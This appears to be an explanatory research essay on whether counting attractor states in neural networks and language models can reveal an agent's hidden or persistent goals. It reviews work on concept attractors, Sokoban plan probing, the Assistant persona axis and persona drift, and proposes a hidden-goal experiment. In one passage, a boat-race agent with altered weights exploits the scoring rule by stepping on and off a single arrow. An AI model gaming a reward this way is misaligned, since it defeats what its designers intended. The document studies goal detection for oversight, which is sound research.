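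Bricknell (2026), in *Mapping LLM attractor states*, looked more directly at how many states one model has, and tried to map several and test how stable each one is. Ko and Geiping describe the result as distinct clusters in DeepSeek-V3 that can be predicted from the input conversation. If the input determines the cluster, the number of clusters found depends on which inputs the researcher tries.

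Researchers could get a more reliable count by starting many conversations with one model from varied prompts and grouping the endings without using the prompts as labels. They could then run the conversations for much longer, estimate how often conversations move between groups, and check whether the count stays the same with other encoders and numbers of clusters. They would also need to disturb settled conversations, for example by inserting an unrelated message, to see whether the conversations return to the same group.

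### Concept attractors inside a model

Some researchers also use "attractor" for patterns in a model's hidden activity. In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts about four fictional worlds, including Narnia and Star Wars. By layer 24, prompts about the same world had similar hidden states even when they shared few words. They suggest that the layers act as contractions that draw the hidden states for each concept towards that concept's own attractor.

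The clusters are real, but they don't show that the model has attractors in the dynamical sense. The model applies each layer once, and the layers have different weights, so it doesn't repeat a fixed update rule until the state settles. A single contraction also has only one fixed point, so it can't send prompts about Narnia and Star Wars to different ones. Chytas and Singh fitted a separate contraction for each concept, but this is weak evidence, because a map that sends every input to a cluster's average is a contraction and fits any tight cluster reasonably well.

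The researchers' "attractor" is usually the average hidden state, at a chosen layer, across prompts about a concept. This average is useful whether or not it attracts anything. In a benchmark about fictional authors, the researchers blocked answers whose hidden states were too similar to the average for a forbidden author. In the hardest version of the benchmark, the filter caught more than 90% of questions about these authors, and the model kept most of its general ability.

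Even for the same model and the same prompts, the number of concept attractors depends on how finely we divide the concepts. English prompts formed two clusters when they came from two datasets with different styles, and Python programs split into object-oriented and procedural clusters. Arithmetic examples grouped first by their number of digits, then by whether they used addition or subtraction, and then by the value added or subtracted.

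## Could an attractor count reveal persistent goals in an agent?

An attractor count can put an upper limit on how many goals an agent could be storing in its network's activity, but it can't show what those goals are. It also doesn't include goals stored elsewhere, such as in the agent's weights or in a file. No published study seems to have used an attractor count to predict what an agent will later pursue.

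### Three tests for a goal-like state

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) contrasts two philosophical accounts of goals. For Daniel Dennett, a system has goals if assuming so lets us reliably predict its actions. For Jerry Fodor, goals are real internal states that cause actions. Only Fodor's account gives us something to look for inside a network, so we can call an internal state goal-like if it passes three tests:

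- Persistence: the state lasts after the input that produced it has gone.
- Recovery: the state returns after a small disturbance.
- Control: changing the state changes what the agent pursues.

A stable fixed point of a network without input passes the persistence and recovery tests by definition. Testing for control requires a separate experiment, and the result can be ambiguous. If we alter a robot's internal state and it goes to the kitchen instead of the bedroom, its goal may have changed, or it may now be wrong about where the bedroom is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) distinguishes these explanations by decoding an agent's map of a grid world from its internal activity and checking whether its moves make sense on that map. An agent that misses its target because its map is wrong can still be acting towards a goal.

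*Goal Encoding in LLMs* cites Cohen and Levesque's requirement that an agent keep a goal while pursuing it and drop it once the goal is achieved or clearly impossible. If an attractor stores the goal, success or failure must therefore produce an input strong enough to push the network's activity out of the attractor's basin.

### From attractors to goals

The argument that attractors could reveal goals has four premises:

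1. An agent that keeps pursuing a goal after the cue for it has gone must store the goal somewhere.
2. It stores the goal in the activity of its network.
3. Activity that persists and recovers from disturbances belongs to an attractor.
4. Each goal has its own attractor, and each attractor has its own goal.

If all four conditions hold, the number of attractors equals the number of goals the agent can store. An attractor the agent never visited in testing would then be a goal nobody had seen it pursue.

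The agent must almost certainly store the goal somewhere, whether in its activity, its weights or its surroundings. It is also fairly safe to link lasting activity to attractors, although a slow point can hold a goal for as long as most tasks last. The assumptions that the goal is stored in the network's activity and that goals match attractors one to one are much weaker.

### How much the activity can remember

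A three-bit memory needs at least eight attractors if it has to last indefinitely under small disturbances. A network with K separate stable fixed points can hold at most log₂ K bits this way, because the only information its activity keeps about the distant past is which attractor it is near. A network with one attractor can therefore hold no bits, and a network with a thousand can hold just under ten.

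The network reaches this limit only if it is equally likely to end up at each attractor. If it ends up at one of eight attractors half the time and splits the other half evenly among the remaining seven, it stores 2.4 bits instead of three. Ságodi and colleagues calculated a similar quantity for their direction-tracking networks. They measured how much information the final stable state retains about the original angle, and this predicted the networks' average long-run error. This is the nearest existing case of attractors predicting later behaviour, but those networks only remembered an angle and did not pursue a goal.

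The limit could still show that an explanation of an agent's behaviour is wrong. Suppose an agent sees one of four colours, waits for a very long time under constant input, and then goes to the target of that colour. If a complete search finds only two attractors under that input, the network can't be storing the colour indefinitely. It may be relying on a slow transient. Or the agent may be using its surroundings as a memory, for example by waiting in a different corner for each colour, which would mean its input was not really constant.

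An attractor count alone cannot identify an agent's goal, because agents with the same attractors can behave differently. Two agents can have identical recurrent weights, and therefore the same attractors under any fixed input, but opposite output weights. Activity that moves one agent towards a target then moves the other away from it.

### One attractor, one target

A small example shows how an agent can always pursue the same target without storing it in an attractor. The agent moves along a line. Its position is p, and its only unit has an activity h that sets its velocity:

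dh/dt = −h + (5 − p)
dp/dt = h

The agent senses its position, p. The target, 5, is a constant in the unit's update rule. If we hold the agent in place, h always settles at 5 − p, so the network has exactly one attractor for each input. If we let the agent move, it ends up at 5 wherever it starts. From rest at 0, it overshoots to about 5.8, turns back, and is within 0.04 of the target after 10 time units.

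No value of h is a goal-like state. If we set h to −10, the agent moves left for a while and then returns to 5. To change the target, we have to change the constant. If we replace 5 with −3, the agent always goes to −3, but the network still has one attractor for each input.

Now add the single two-state unit with w = 2, and let its sign determine whether the target is 5 or −5. The sign passes all three tests, because it lasts, survives small disturbances, and sends the agent to the other target if we reverse it. Here the count is right, but it is easy to build agents for which it is wrong:

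| What sets the target | Internal attractors for a fixed input | Possible targets |
|---|---|---|
| a constant in the update rule | 1 | 1 |
| the sign of a two-state unit | 2 | 2 |
| a constant, with an idle two-state unit | 2 | 1 |
| a number on a signpost that the agent reads | 1 | one for each number |

Goals can also combine. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of combining the goals of running the Boston marathon and avoiding injury into the goal of running it without getting injured. If an agent has ten component goals and stores each in its own two-state unit, it has 1,024 attractors, one for each combination. The count doesn't identify the ten component goals, which we would need to know to understand the agent.

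### Goals outside the network's activity

Limiting the argument to goals that change while the agent is running would rule out the agent with a constant target as a counterexample. But the count would then not cover any goal that training has fixed in the weights. These goals may be the most persistent, since no change in the network's activity can remove them.

Agents built on language models can also keep goals in the text the model reads. An instruction at the start of that text can last for the whole task without any attractor in the model's activity. If the agent saves the instruction to a file, the instruction can remain available even after the original text is deleted.

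An instruction's position can matter as much as its presence. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) removed a persona from the system prompt, the part of the text with the highest authority, but left it elsewhere in the conversation. In one example, the agent began to treat its own persona, "Paul", as another person. When the user contradicted the agent, it returned to the persona.

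We could instead count the attractors of the agent and its environment together. In the example on the line, this larger system has one attractor, at p = 5 and h = 0. We can read the target from its position, but not from the number of attractors. If we put a wall at 3, however, an agent that starts at 0 stops there with h = 2, still pushing towards 5. The attractor's position is then where the agent ends up rather than what it is pursuing. The debate endpoints that Ko and Geiping measured also belong to a larger system, since they depend on both speakers.

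### Agents that settle into cycles

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the combined system of agent and environment in mazes and video games. In the maze task, an agent sees only the nine squares around it and has to find a goal on a 10 × 10 grid. After each attempt, the agent returns to the start of the same maze with its network activity intact, so it can use what it learned on earlier attempts.

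After a few attempts, the agent repeated the same route, and its internal activity followed a closed loop. When the researchers disturbed the agent's activity or its environment, its activity soon returned to the loop. Small disturbances shrank on average in trained networks and grew in untrained ones. Similar routes also corresponded to similar loops.

The researchers then tested whether the loops affect behaviour. They gave an agent the part of the activity most closely related to the route and randomised the rest. The agent could then follow the best route almost immediately and typically settled into it after about 50 steps instead of about 250. When they randomised only the route-related part, the advantage disappeared.

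These loops pass the recovery test, but the evidence on the other two tests is weaker. The loops depend on the agent seeing the same sequence of observations on every attempt, so the experiments do not show that the loops would last without input. The injected activity carried information about how to reach the goal of the maze, not about which goal to pursue. Li and colleagues did not use the number of loops to predict behaviour.

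A simpler decision task provides clearer evidence of persistence. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a network that learned from rewards to make a choice and hold it over a delay. The network stored the two possible choices in two stable fixed points. With ambiguous stimuli, however, networks trained by reinforcement learning tended to oscillate, while networks trained on correct answers mostly settled at fixed points.

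### Changing an agent's plan

The most detailed experiments on internal plans use Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent must push boxes onto targets. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read a recurrent agent's plans from its activity. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate with each round of computation, which suggests the agent was improving its plan.

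The researchers then changed the agent's plan in 200 specially designed levels, where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. They altered its activity to mark the short route as one it would never take and the long route as its intended path. The agent took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered, compared with about 30% when they used random probes. Similar changes to the route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases.

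These results show that the activity controls the agent's route, but the goal stayed the same, since an intervention counted as successful only if the agent still solved the level. The researchers also repeated part of the intervention at every step, so the experiment doesn't show that the new plan would have lasted by itself.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, located the plan more precisely in a similar network. The network's activity consists of 96 grids, or channels, that match the layout of the board, and they found that 59 of these store future moves. Erasing what those 59 had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37, so the agent needs the plan it holds in memory.

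The goal seems to be in the weights. Some of the network's connections detect the boxes and targets and start a path at each one. Others extend these paths one square at a time until they meet, and cut back any path that runs into an obstacle. The activity holds a different plan for each level, but the same weights make every plan lead to the targets. We could at best learn about plans by counting lasting activity patterns. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found no evidence that such a network holds several plans at once, so even if we knew how many plans it could form, we would not know how many it is considering.

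### A different strategy for the same reward

Huang and colleagues, who removed the fixed points from a three-bit memory network without damaging its memory, also applied their method to agents. They searched for weights that kept the estimated reward about the same while making an agent's actions as different as possible. They did not count attractors in these experiments.

One agent was a 64-unit recurrent network that controlled a simulated fly looking for the source of a smell. The original agent flew upwind when it detected the smell and swept from side to side when it lost the smell. After the weight changes, it still looked for the source, but it followed the edge of the plume and swept less often. It found the source at least as reliably as before under normal conditions, and more than twice as often when the wind changed direction.

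In another task, a boat race on a small square track, the changes affected how the agent earned its reward. Every move deducts 1 point, and entering one of four arrow tiles clockwise earns 3. The designers want the agent to go round the track. A lap takes eight moves and earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points, or half a point per move. But stepping onto an arrow and back off also earns half a point per move, because the two moves together earn 3 − 2 = 1 point.

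Huang and colleagues trained ten agents on their actual progress round the track, and all ten learned to do laps. The researchers then changed the weights while preserving the points earned. The three agents whose behaviour changed most ended up stepping on and off a single arrow and made no progress.

Counting internal attractors could not have revealed this change, because the agents' networks had no recurrent activity and chose each move from the current board alone. If we treat the agent and the board as one system and assume that the agent always takes its preferred move, the original agent cycles around the track and the altered one repeats a cycle of two moves. Each cycle is a single attractor, so the count is the same for both, and we would have to look at the cycle itself to notice that the agent was exploiting the scoring rule.

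### Does the Assistant persona pull a model back?

The closest thing to a goal-like state that researchers have measured in language models is the "Assistant", the helpful character that companies train their models to play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three open models as they played 275 other roles, such as a bard or a consultant. They subtracted the average activity for these roles from the average for the Assistant. The result is a direction, the Assistant Axis, along which they could measure how close a model was to its usual character.

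The character passes a version of the control test. Pushing the activity towards the Assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful role. "Activation capping", which raises the activity along the axis whenever it falls below a set minimum, reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four standard tests. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that minimums calibrated in English don't transfer to other languages, so a single minimum may not identify the Assistant in every conversation. These experiments changed what the models were willing to do, which is not quite the same as changing a goal they were working towards.

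There is less evidence of persistence. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message, not on where the model was before. A stronger test would measure whether adding the previous position to the latest message improves the prediction of the current position.

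In one conversation, a prompt made the model Qwen play a broker of illegal trading tips. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activity returned to the Assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. Lu and colleagues describe this as evidence of an "Assistant attractor". But such ordinary requests normally produce Assistant-like activity, so they may have caused the return without any attractor.

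*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) offers better evidence of a pull. Over 100 turns, models told to be cold became warmer, and models told to be sarcastic became less hostile. Each model's style moved towards its normal style at that point in a conversation, rather than changing at random.

Long coding sessions can have the opposite effect. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models and found that some drifted substantially from their usual manner. Shortening the session record did not reliably reset them, but a single "anchor" largely did. The sessions came from other models, so the study doesn't show whether a model would drift the same way in its own session. Neither study can rule out that the Assistant is a typical response to certain kinds of text, with no stable state of its own.

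### An experiment with hidden goals

A direct test would need agents small enough for an exact count and a task in which we know where the goal must be stored. For example, researchers could train agents with 20 ReLU units in a room with four coloured targets. At the start of each trial, the agent sees a colour. It then waits for 10 to 20 steps in a closed booth, where its input is constant. When the door opens, it earns a reward for reaching the target of that colour.

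The experiment should have three groups of 50 agents. In the first group, the colour disappears before the wait, so the agent has to remember it. In the second, the colour stays visible throughout. In the third, the rewarded colour is always red, so training can build the goal into the weights.

Most agents are always moving, so there is no obvious constant input under which to look for attractors. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) dealt with this by giving a navigating network the average of its four possible actions as feedback and letting its activity settle. After about 25 steps, the activity became less informative about the agent's position because the network was approaching fixed points irrelevant to the task. The booth instead provides a constant input that the agent actually receives.

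The test would then have four steps:

1. Freeze the weights and count the attractors under the booth's input, using an exhaustive search for fixed points and long simulations for the rest.
2. Before testing behaviour, use the count to predict how many different targets each agent will pursue after a wait of 1,000 steps.
3. Run the long waits with different colours and small disturbances, and compare the results with the predictions.
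4. Set the agent's activity to each attractor in turn, open the door and see where the agent goes.

The count would have to predict behaviour better than a simple alternative, such as the number of targets the agent pursues after a 40-step wait. If it succeeds only when the colour disappears, it is useful only for agents we already know must store their goals in their activity.

The most interesting cases would be attractors that no training colour leads to. If an agent starts from one of these and always goes to the same place, researchers should move the targets and add obstacles. If the agent finds a new way to the same target, it has something like a goal. If it instead repeats the same turns and walks into a wall, the attractor has stored only a sequence of moves.

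Finally, the researchers could use Huang and colleagues' method to search for weights that remove the fixed points but preserve behaviour after short waits. If the altered agents still pursue all four targets after 1,000 steps, counting fixed points is not enough to predict their behaviour, and the researchers would need to find out what else maintains the goals.
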